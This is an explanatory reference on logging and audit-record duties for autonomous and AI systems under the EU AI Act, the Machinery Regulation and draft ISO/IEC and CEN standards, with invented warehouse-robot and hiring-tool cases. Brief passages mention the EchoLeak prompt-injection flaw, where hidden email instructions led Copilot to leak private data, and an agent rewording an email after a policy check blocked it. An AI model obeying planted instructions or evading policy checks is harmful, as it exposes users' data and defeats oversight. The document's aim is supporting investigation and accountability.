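# Audit records for autonomous systems: what regulators and standards require, and how the records serve incident investigation

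## What an audit record is and what regulators use it for

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, trading algorithms and AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools such as a browser or a payment account. An audit record is the data such a system stored as it acted, in a form an outsider can check. Inspectors depend mostly on this stored data to learn what happened, because they cannot ask a person who performed each step.

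Standards bodies define "autonomous" slightly differently. *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper on a draft transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, applies the term to any system that can make decisions itself in response to some input, with varying degrees of human intervention. Loan-recommendation software meets that definition even if a bank employee approves each loan, but records matter most when nobody reviews a decision before it takes effect.

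### Events, logs and audit records

The smallest unit in a record is the event. A draft European logging standard of May 2026, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances. A note extends this to expected changes that do not occur. For example, a brake's failure to engage may be the most important event in an accident, but software that writes an entry only when something happens will not record it.

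A log is the time-ordered record of events that a system writes automatically. An audit record is a log together with the context an outsider needs to check it, such as the software version, the settings, the permissions in force and any human approvals. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a log with too little content. An AI agent queries a database, and the log shows that the call took place but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

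The same paper distinguishes auditability, auditing and accountability, terms that people often use interchangeably. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct and check its behaviour. Auditing is reconstructing and checking that behaviour. The goal is accountability, which means determining whether the system complied with the rules and, if it did not, who is responsible.

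Nian and colleagues prove in a few lines that an auditor cannot tell from a log whether an agent system followed a rule if the log lacks the information the rule depends on. For example, an auditor who applies the rule "this tool requires prior user approval" to a log can reach one of three results: comply, violate, or undecidable. If no relevant entry records whether the user approved, the result is always "undecidable", however many other events the log contains. Their broader claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, seems too strong if taken literally, since a company can accept responsibility for an accident, or a law can impose it, without anyone reconstructing what happened.

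### Four uses, and what each one needs

Public bodies use audit records to check that systems comply with rules, monitor them in service, find the causes of incidents and assign liability. These uses require different information, so the published version of the IEEE standard sets separate levels of transparency for certifiers, investigators and expert advisers, as IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains.

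A conformity check compares the system in use with the system that the rules allow. *Recital 71* of the EU AI Act gives this as one reason for keeping records on high-risk AI systems, alongside traceability, the ability to follow a system's history and operation from its records. According to *IEEE P7001*, certifiers need at least a technical specification and documents showing how the manufacturer tested the system. Stricter levels may add source code and, for systems that learn, the composition and origin of the training data. Most of this information is in documents, and the log shows whether the product in service still matches them.

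The European Commission's text of *Article 12* of the same Act lists post-market monitoring, which means watching systems in service, as one of the purposes of logs. The useful signal is usually a trend, such as a slow fall in detection accuracy or a growing number of near misses, which a very detailed recording of a few seconds on one machine does little to reveal. The monitoring body therefore needs comparable entries from many machines over long periods.

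Those ten seconds may be what matters for finding a cause. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) organises an investigation around what happened, why it happened and what changes would prevent a repeat. Explaining why it happened takes evidence from outside the machine as well as details of the events before and during the accident and, ideally, of the machine's internal decision process. Investigators commonly use the "Swiss cheese" model, in which every safety defence (an alarm, operator training, a management decision) has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. A log from the machine alone covers only some of these defences. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for a dedicated accident investigation recorder, a device or software module modelled on the aircraft flight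 recorder that securely stores sensor data, actuator data and control decisions.

In liability cases, lawyers and expert witnesses need the material that certifiers, investigators and users hold, and they must be able to interpret an accident investigator's findings. *IEEE P7001* notes that they may also look at how the manufacturer manages quality in general. The paper says little about how strong the evidence has to be. In a dispute over money, one side has a reason to attack the record, so proof that nobody altered it probably matters more here than in the other uses.

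A log that developers keep for debugging can fail all four. The draft ISO/IEC standard on AI logging (2025) lists both technical troubleshooting and higher-level governance as purposes, but habits that suit troubleshooting can make a log less useful for governance. Developers know which version they installed, so they may not log it, which leaves nothing to compare in the conformity check. They record more detail while looking for a fault and less afterwards, which invalidates any comparison over time. They can usually edit or delete the file, which weakens it as evidence in court.

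Investigators have more trouble finding the cause of an incident because many tools record little beyond the successful path. Nian and colleagues report that retries, fallbacks and approvals are often missing or poorly represented in the records of AI agents. In their example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the first draft, that the agent tried again with different wording, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor reading this log cannot tell whether the email was ordinary or a retry that got around the policy.

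Records may also be deleted before harm comes to light. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that Anthropic, an AI developer, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. The paper recommends a default period that developers can extend when an incident needs further investigation, and longer storage from the start in riskier settings such as financial decisions.

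### Safety investigation, enforcement and litigation

A single accident can lead to three inquiries with different aims. One is a safety investigation, which looks for causes to prevent a recurrence. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. The 2017 version of its rules describes these investigations as fact-finding proceedings that have no adverse parties and are not meant to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame (NTSB, 2017). Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention applies the same principle to international civil aviation, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains.

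Enforcement is meant to establish whether someone broke a rule, and can end in a penalty or an order to correct a product. Litigation settles who owes what to whom among parties with opposing interests. Enforcement, litigation and a safety investigation can all run at the same time. The NTSB rules on aviation accidents expressly leave the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, free to collect data for enforcement while the safety investigation proceeds.

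The case for keeping safety investigations separate from efforts to assign blame is that people speak more openly when nobody can use their words to punish them. Winfield and colleagues write that in aviation, the information investigators collect on major accidents may be used only for safety, and that airlines and hospitals often apply a similar rule to their internal safety teams. It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to machine records. A recorder does not choose what to disclose, but the company that decides what it stores might leave information out if it expects the file to reach a prosecutor or a claimant.

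### Seven questions for an investigator

Nian and colleagues pose five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether the record can settle compliance, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Ezell and colleagues list the evidence an investigator of AI agents would want, including inputs, actions, timestamps, software versions, settings and details of the tools the agent used. Combined, and aimed at explaining an incident, the two lists come to roughly seven questions:

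1. What did the system perceive or receive?
2. What did it do, and when?
3. Which software version, model and settings were running?
4. Who or what was in control, and with what authority?
5. What did people and safeguards do?
6. Why did the system choose that action?
7. Is the record complete and unaltered?

Older accident data suggest that questions 4 and 5 matter even for a machine that runs itself. Winfield and colleagues summarise a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots or similar machines between 1989 and 2006. Only about 20% happened during undisturbed automated runs, and many were associated with troubleshooting. A record that covered only normal automatic operation would have missed most of what mattered in those cases. Those were industrial robots, and newer machines may fail in other ways.

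Question 6 is the hardest to answer. The draft IEEE standard's scale for accident investigators runs from 0 to 5 and includes recording the reasons for high-level decisions only from level 4, because this requires access to internal processes that a robot's ordinary software interface does not expose. Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, which appears to make this easier, but Ezell and colleagues warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Investigators can use it as evidence to compare with the inputs and, where possible, with a rerun of the same version on the same inputs.

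EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, illustrates the gap. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Public information doesn't show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or distinguished them and complied anyway. The two explanations could call for different repairs.

For question 7, Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry undetected. At level 1, the log is append-only, so entries stay in place and in order. Level 2 links each entry to the one before with a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the content, so altering one entry breaks the links after it. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let a third party verify the record without relying on the system that produced it. These measures protect only the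 entries that exist and cannot show that the system recorded everything it should have.

### An invented example: the warehouse robot

Suppose a wheeled robot carrying shelves through a warehouse hits a worker crouching to pick up a box, and breaks her ankle. A good audit record might contain the following.

| Question | Entry in the record | Unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | 14:07:29.4: scanner detects an object 2.1 m ahead; software labels it "packaging" | Whether the sensor missed the worker or the software mislabelled her |
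| 2. Action and time | Speed 1.5 m/s until a brake command at 14:07:30.6; contact at 14:07:30.8 | Whether the command came late or the brakes failed |
| 3. Version and settings | New software since the previous night; braking distance for packaging cut from 1.5 m to 0.3 m | Whether the robot still matched the version that the manufacturer tested |
| 4. Control and authority | Automatic mode; the warehouse's scheduling program issued the job and allowed entry to the aisle | Whether someone was steering remotely, and whether the robot was allowed in the aisle |
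| 5. People and safeguards | Supervisor mutes the aisle gate at 13:50; the gate's expected stop signal never arrives | Whether the gate failed, someone switched it off, or it worked and the log missed it |
| 6. Reason | Planning software ranks "continue" above "slow down" because of the label "packaging" | Whether the label or something else, such as a delivery deadline, drove the choice |
| 7. Integrity | Unbroken entry numbers and hashes; an outside body holds a copy | Whether a gap means lost data or deletion |

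With only the first two entries, an investigator would conclude that the robot mistook a person for packaging and braked too late, and would tell the manufacturer to improve its detector. The third entry implicates whoever shortened the braking distance, since the old setting would probably have stopped the robot in time despite the wrong label. The fifth implicates the warehouse, whose gate should have kept robots out of an occupied aisle. A missing entry can therefore bias the explanation towards the causes that the record does cover. If the record included the muted gate but not the changed setting, the supervisor might take most of the blame. Winfield and colleagues cite research that calls this a "moral crumple zone", where human operators are blamed for failures not entirely in their control.

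EU law will soon require manufacturers to provide part of such a record. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to a trade article by van der Zwaan (2026), an executive at Solid Sands. Annex III requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of any intervention in that software or its configuration. The machine must also support a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload. These records should be enough to answer question 3 and give some help with question 7.

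Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year. If the robot falls into this class, the records might have to include the "packaging" label and the ranking of options, depending on how manufacturers interpret "safety-related decisions". The records are less likely to include the gate, because it belongs to the warehouse, not the robot.

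Under both retention duties in the European Union's machinery rules, the data serve "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity after a reasoned request from a competent national authority, which fits the first of the four uses. Neither provision mentions safety investigators or an injured worker's lawyer, or specifies whether they could obtain the same file by another legal route.

Even with a complete record, an investigator would still need to interview people. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident in which one volunteer wore a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers acted as investigators, interviewed the injured person and the witnesses, and then considered the testimony alongside the data from the robot's recorder. In the warehouse, the log would show the minute the supervisor muted the gate,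 but the investigator would have to talk to the supervisor to learn that the gate had been giving false alarms all week.

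## What the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log, keep and report

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets logging duties only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These systems span many sectors, whereas the Machinery Regulation covers one family of products. The Act splits the duties between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority.

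### Which systems count as high-risk, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, they include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, policing, migration and the courts. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example under employment. Annex I lists existing EU safety laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

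Most of the autonomous systems in the first section of this reference fall outside these duties. Section B of Annex I lists sectors with their own safety regimes, including motor vehicles and aviation, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) confirms that AI inside those products is exempt from the Act's incident reporting. Annex III does not list trading algorithms, and it covers an AI agent only if the provider intends the agent for one of the listed uses, such as screening job applicants.

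The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, took the warehouse robot out of the scope of these requirements in July 2026 by moving machinery into Section B. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for logging, log retention, monitoring and incident reporting to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Robot manufacturers should therefore have similar duties, but the Commission will decide the wording.

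The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems.

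A grace period could matter more than the delay. If a provider lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring tool that first reached the market in November 2027 could run for years without a compliant log. Software changes often, so the effect of the grace period will depend heavily on which updates count as "significant" design changes. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

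Sources give different dates for the start of incident reporting. The amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the reporting duty is in a later chapter, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. These later dates seem right in practice, because the rules that make a system high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which systems a provider would have to report on.

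The amendment does not change the wording of the main articles on logging, retention, access and reporting (12, 19, 21, 26, 73 and 74). But by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where equivalent sector rules may replace certain duties for products still in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council gave it this power over Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the duties on logging, log retention and authorities' access to logs.

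### What the system has to record

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. This is a requirement on the system's design, and other articles set how long the logs must be kept.

The European Commission's text of the article requires the log to capture events relevant to identifying situations where the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. A substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

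The three purposes do not include reconstructing an incident. "Traceability" is a general aim of the article, and events that reveal a risk will often be the ones an investigator wants, so the overlap should be large. But a provider could log weekly accuracy figures and every software change, plausibly claim to have served all three purposes, and still have no record of how the system treated a particular person on a particular day.

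Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database, is the only use for which Article 12 lists fields. The log must contain at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item reflects a separate rule in Article 14, under which two people must normally confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This record would be useful to someone whom the police stopped because of a false match, since it would show which image caused the stop and who confirmed the match. It would not necessarily show the software version or the similarity score at which the system declared a match. Because the input requirement covers only matches, the log may contain no record of a person whom the system wrongly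 failed to recognise.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their systems generate, and Article 26 requires deployers to do the same, but each must keep only the logs under its own control. The provider of a hiring tool probably holds most of the log if an employer uses the tool through the provider's website, but the employer probably does if it runs the tool on its own servers. Often both will hold part of the log, and an investigator will have to combine the parts.

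A third company may hold another part of the records, such as when a provider builds its tool on someone else's AI model. Article 25 requires the supplier and provider to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council kept that duty in their amended version of the Act and added fines for breaching it. The article does not mention logs, so a provider that wants the supplier's logs after an incident would be wise to ask for them in the contract.

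The retention period must be appropriate to the system's intended purpose and at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is much longer than the 30-day default that Ezell and colleagues found at Anthropic. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, which can mean a longer period.

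Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation, quality-management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after putting the system on the market, compared with a minimum of six months for logs. The difference is sensible because logs can be huge and full of personal data, while documentation is compact and contains little. But it means that evidence of what a system did may be deleted years before evidence of how the provider designed it.

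### Monitoring in service

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check that the system still complies. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation and so must be kept for ten years.

The original Act required a binding template for this plan. The European Parliament and Council replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit the plan to their own organisation. That deadline is three months before the first high-risk duties apply, which is late for a provider deciding what to log. The change may make it harder for authorities to compare monitoring data across providers.

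Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system's operation in line with the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products already on the market).

### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

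The report is due immediately after the provider establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces them, vary with the harm:

- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, and for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means unlawful harm to people's collective interests across several member states;
- ten days for a death, with a duty to report as soon as the provider suspects a link;
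- fifteen days for everything else.

The reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Providers may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

The reporting rules differ for some providers. The European Parliament and Council now direct most reports to the AI Office, a department of the Commission, when one company makes both a general-purpose AI model and the high-risk system built on it. Under Article 73, providers of medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, as do providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties. Providers report an injury involving an AI medical device through the medical-device reporting system instead.

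Breaches of fundamental rights are the hardest category to apply, because the Act sets no threshold for them. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, providers should report only infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender. This threshold would spare authorities many minor reports. But a single rejected applicant cannot see the scale, and neither can the employer unless somebody adds up the results of many decisions. In these cases, whether anyone recognises a reportable incident may depend on the log.

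The guidance is late and appears to be unfinished. Article 73 required it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced the draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November. The Commission planned to issue the final guidance in 2026, according to its notice in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft after the July amendment. Some of the draft's lists of examples end in a blank, and it counts machinery among the products subject to Article 73, which the amendment has since changed.

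### Investigating without spoiling the evidence

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Article 73 gives evidence only limited protection. The provider has to inform the authority before carrying out an investigation that alters the system, but the article does not require it to wait for permission. Read literally, the rule restricts only alterations made as part of an investigation, so a provider might argue that it does not cover a routine update. The rule also binds only the provider. An employer whose server deletes old logs every night is not altering the system as part of an investigation, and Article 73 does not clearly require the employer to stop the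 deletion.

The European Commission's draft would close part of this gap. Providers would have to notify the authority of any change that could hamper its assessment, including software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. Deployers would have 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. If the provider did not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would take on the provider's obligations, presumably including the duty to notify the authority of such changes.

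A provider that learns its system is harming people should fix it quickly, but the fix may overwrite the version that caused the harm. For most software, the provider could preserve the evidence with little effort by saving a complete copy of the system and its logs before changing anything. Unfortunately, neither the article nor the draft expressly calls for such a copy.

### What authorities can demand

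If a competent authority makes a reasoned request, Article 21 requires the provider to hand over all the documentation needed to show that the system complies and to give access to the logs under the provider's control. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with authorities.

Article 74 goes further by letting market surveillance authorities obtain full access to the documentation and to the data sets that the provider used for training, validation and testing, where relevant and as far as their tasks require. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. The article also extends the general powers of EU product-safety law to AI, including powers to require data and inspect premises without notice.

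The AI Office can order operators of the systems it supervises to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. The European Parliament and Council granted this power in addition to the ordinary powers of a market surveillance authority, which suggests that national authorities cannot rely on the Act to issue an equivalent order. Such orders can be very useful when an investigation starts early, but they cannot recover logs that the operator has already deleted.

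Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request the same material from the market surveillance authority under the amended Article 77, and the authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. These bodies also keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The Act gives no comparable access to safety investigators as such or to the person harmed. However, Article 86 entitles people affected by many high-risk decisions to have the deployer explain the system's role.

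### An invented example: the hiring system

Suppose a retailer uses a tool to score job applications in a single large recruitment round. The tool gives low scores to applications from certain postcodes, which in that city mostly screens out one ethnic minority. The retailer notices the pattern nine months later, when a personnel analyst prepares the annual statistics.

| Date | What happens | What the Act requires |
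|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2028 | The provider first puts the tool on the EU market | Technical documentation kept until 1 February 2038 |
| 6 March 2028 | The retailer scores 2,000 applications | Logs kept for at least six months |
| 7 September 2028 | The retailer deletes the March logs | Nothing further, if six months was an appropriate period |
| 6 December 2028 | The analyst notices the pattern | Retailer informs the provider immediately (within 24 hours, in the draft guidance) |
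| 7 December 2028 | The provider learns of the incident | Provider investigates, and informs the authority before altering the tool |
| 21 December 2028 | The provider sends its report | Fifteen-day limit, counted from the retailer's discovery |
| 28 December 2028 | The authority responds | Appropriate measures within seven days of the report |

Everyone in the table may have met their deadlines, but the main evidence is gone. If the retailer had recruited in the same way in three member states at once, the incident might have counted as a widespread infringement. The report would then have been due on 8 December, but the logs would still have been lost.

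The authority could still read the documentation, examine any training data the provider has kept, and run the tool on test applications that differ only in postcode. If the provider kept the March version, these checks would probably show that the tool discriminates. They would not identify the applicants who lost out or show how far the retailer's staff relied on the scores. If the retailer had used the tool continuously, the logs from June onwards would have survived and the authority would have much better evidence. A six-month minimum is therefore weakest for one-off uses and for faults that an update has since removed.

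The strongest argument against the retailer is that six months was too short to be an "appropriate" retention period. Bias in hiring is a statistical pattern that often takes a full year of figures to see, and a retention period shorter than the retailer's own reporting cycle is hard to defend. An authority might well accept this argument, but the retailer would have had little warning, since the Act does not explain how to work out the appropriate period.

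The AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in place, and under the GDPR an organisation may keep personal data only as long as it needs it for its purpose. An employer therefore has a reason to delete the files of people it did not hire. People who need their data for a legal claim can require the holder to restrict its use instead of erasing it, but they would have to suspect discrimination before the deletion date, which in this example nobody did.

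Testing for ethnic bias usually requires knowing people's ethnicity. Article 4a, added in 2026, lets providers and deployers process such sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A provider that finds and fixes the postcode problem must therefore delete part of the evidence that the problem existed. It could, and probably should, keep aggregate results that identify nobody.

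Anti-discrimination law gives employers a reason to keep more records than the AI Act requires. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none, which would be difficult without logs. This may be a stronger incentive to retain hiring logs than the six-month rule.

### How the Act answers the seven questions

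Applied to an ordinary Annex III system such as the hiring tool, the Act guarantees rather few of the answers an investigator needs.

| Question | What the Act guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | Nothing specific outside biometric identification | Whether the log stores the application or only a score |
| 2. Action and time | Automatic recording of relevant events | Which events, and how precisely timed |
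| 3. Version and settings | Documentation of versions and changes, for ten years | Which version handled a given case |
| 4. Control and authority | Deployers must assign people to oversee the system | Who was in charge at the time |
| 5. People and safeguards | Documentation of the oversight measures | Whether anyone reviewed or overrode the result |
| 6. Reason | An explanation for affected people in many cases | Whether the log contains anything to base it on |
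| 7. Integrity | Protection against unauthorised outsiders | Whether the provider or deployer could edit the log |

Question 3 is the best covered, because the documentation should at least show which versions existed. An investigator who knows the date of an incident can often work out the likely version from the release history, unless customers received the update at different times.

The Act is weakest on question 7. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. That does not cover the provider and the deployer, who are authorised and are the ones with a motive to change an awkward entry. Article 12 does not require an append-only log, hashes or signatures. The Act does not expressly rule out even a level 0 log, the least protected kind on the scale that Nian and colleagues propose.

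### Should the Act list the fields?

Article 12 prescribes log fields for biometric identification but not for every high-risk system. The argument for leaving the fields open is that high-risk systems have little in common. A surgical robot's sensor readings and a hiring tool's scores call for different logs, and a single list covering both would include entries that each system does not need. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that even general standards may be unable to set out every event and data item. Providers have to weigh the system's purpose and risks against the volume of data it produces and the resources it has. Fixed fields could also require providers to store personal data unnecessarily, and a list written into legislation is slow to update as technology changes.

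However, the provider chooses which fields to log, and an investigator may later have to question that provider. The provider may leave out something inconvenient or, more likely, fail to foresee what will matter. The result is then the "undecidable" verdict that Nian and colleagues describe, and no access power in Article 74 will change it. Open wording also makes enforcement harder, because an authority has to show that a provider's log was inadequate for its purposes before it can object to a missing field. Logs that differ between providers are also difficult to compare, which makes it harder to spot a fault that several products share.

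The objections to a long list are weak against a short one. Almost any system can record the time, the software version, a reference to the input, the output, and whether a person changed the result. The JRC itself suggests that standards could require all systems to log at least timestamps, versions, and user actions and decisions, with a documented logging plan for everything else. In the hiring example, these records would take up little space, and the reference to the input could point to a file that the employer deletes separately under data-protection law.

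Legislators left this core to technical standards, chiefly the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. Providers do not have to follow a standard, but they gain a presumption of conformity if they follow a European one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal.

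## International and European standards for AI logs

Two draft standards turn the open-ended wording of Article 12 into requirements that engineers can build and test against. ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes logging for any AI system. prEN 18229-1, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, targets Article 12 specifically.

### How the two drafts divide the work

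Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN aim to avoid writing parallel standards on the same subject. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, calls the logging drafts one of the clearest examples of this cooperation in the AI Act programme. The international text contains the technical specification, and the European text fits that specification into the law, with an annex that maps its clauses to the Act.

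The European draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a "normative reference", so the parts it cites become requirements of the European standard too. The draft also cites two European standards, on quality management and on risk management. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed the quality management standard as published in July 2026 and the risk management standard as still under development. The risk management standard matters more for logging, because a provider has to identify what could go wrong before it can decide which events to log.

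ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft by June 2026. At that stage national bodies approve or reject the text and can no longer rewrite it. The standard was most likely still unpublished in early December 2026, though this is hard to confirm. The Luxembourg data sheet still listed it as under development in July, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an undated catalogue entry, labels it a final draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, calls it "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which looks like the name of a published standard, but gives the German version the prefix for a final draft.

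prEN 18229-1 is further behind. CEN opened the public enquiry, in which national members comment and vote, on 28 May 2026, and no later stage appears in the public listings. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote that normally follows. Comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version. If CEN uses this shortcut for the logging standard, weaknesses that reviewers spotted in 2026 could remain in the first edition.

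The presumption of conformity will take longer still, because the European Commission checks that a standard accurately reflects the law before citing it. CEN-CENELEC plan to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to Annex III systems. In those six months, the Commission has to complete its review, and providers who waited for the final text have to finish any redesign.

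### How ISO/IEC 24970 selects what to log

National bodies voted on an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026. The draft shows the standard's approach, though the final text may differ in detail. According to ISO/IEC, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and the answer can change as users and conditions change. Logging also costs money and can slow the system down. The draft therefore makes risk the basis for deciding which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events it should log.

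Evidence can disappear at each step. In the warehouse example, the robot's software might not detect changes to its settings, such as the shortened braking distance. It might detect them but treat them as routine maintenance, or the provider might consider them relevant but leave them out of the log to save storage. A provider that saw braking distance as a risk would probably keep the entry, but one that considered only sensor failures might not.

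In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Under the draft, a log entry "can" include a timestamp, an identifier for the component that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. The draft's traceability clause recommends timestamps but does not require them. Any timestamp must, however, be precise enough for the type of event and the system's purpose.

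VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the German electrical engineering association's summary of the draft, lists timestamps among the information that logs "must" capture. Either a later clause is stricter than the traceability clause, or the summary does not clearly separate requirements from recommendations. The difference matters a great deal to an investigator. The warehouse robot issued its brake command 0.2 seconds before it hit the worker. If the log dropped fractions of a second, the entries for the command and the impact would both read 14:07:30, and an investigator could not tell from the times alone whether braking began before or after the impact. The draft recommends that entries appear in the order of the events where this is technically feasible, which would show which came first but not how much time passed between them.

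Logging functions must also make the links between events traceable, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. Engineers often do this by giving all entries about the same task a shared identifier. An investigator could then follow the warehouse robot from the sensor reading to the label "packaging", the decision to continue and the brake command. Without the identifier, the investigator has to match entries by time, which gets difficult when several components run in parallel with slightly different clocks.

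The draft allows the logging component to be part of the AI system or a separate device or service. A separate one is usually better for investigations, since it may keep working after the main system crashes and a different team can control it. The draft also includes a subclause on monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which could help to distinguish a period with no events from one in which the component had failed.

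The list of required contents for the technical documentation is perhaps the most useful part for an outsider. Where applicable, the provider has to explain and justify its criteria for selecting events, the precision of its timestamps and the limits that storage or privacy placed on the log. It also has to specify what happens in a failure, such as the log's memory filling up. An investigator who finds no entry for a braking change could then check whether the system was supposed to record one. Because the AI Act requires documentation to be kept for ten years, this explanation should also outlast most logs.

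### Triggers and contents

ISO/IEC 24970 groups the occasions for logging into three kinds of trigger:

- **Operation:** software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes, and the transmission of information to users.
- **Automated monitoring:** signs of an adversarial attack (an input crafted to fool the model), unwanted bias, inputs outside the range the system was built for, and model drift, a gradual change in how well the model fits the data it receives.
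- **Human oversight:** interventions and checks by people.

Automated monitoring can catch problems that no single log entry shows. A bias monitor on the hiring tool might have flagged the low scores for certain postcodes within days instead of nine months later. But somebody has to build the monitor, decide which groups to compare and set a threshold. If the monitor compared only men and women, the log would contain no alert about the postcodes, and an investigator could easily conclude that there was no bias.

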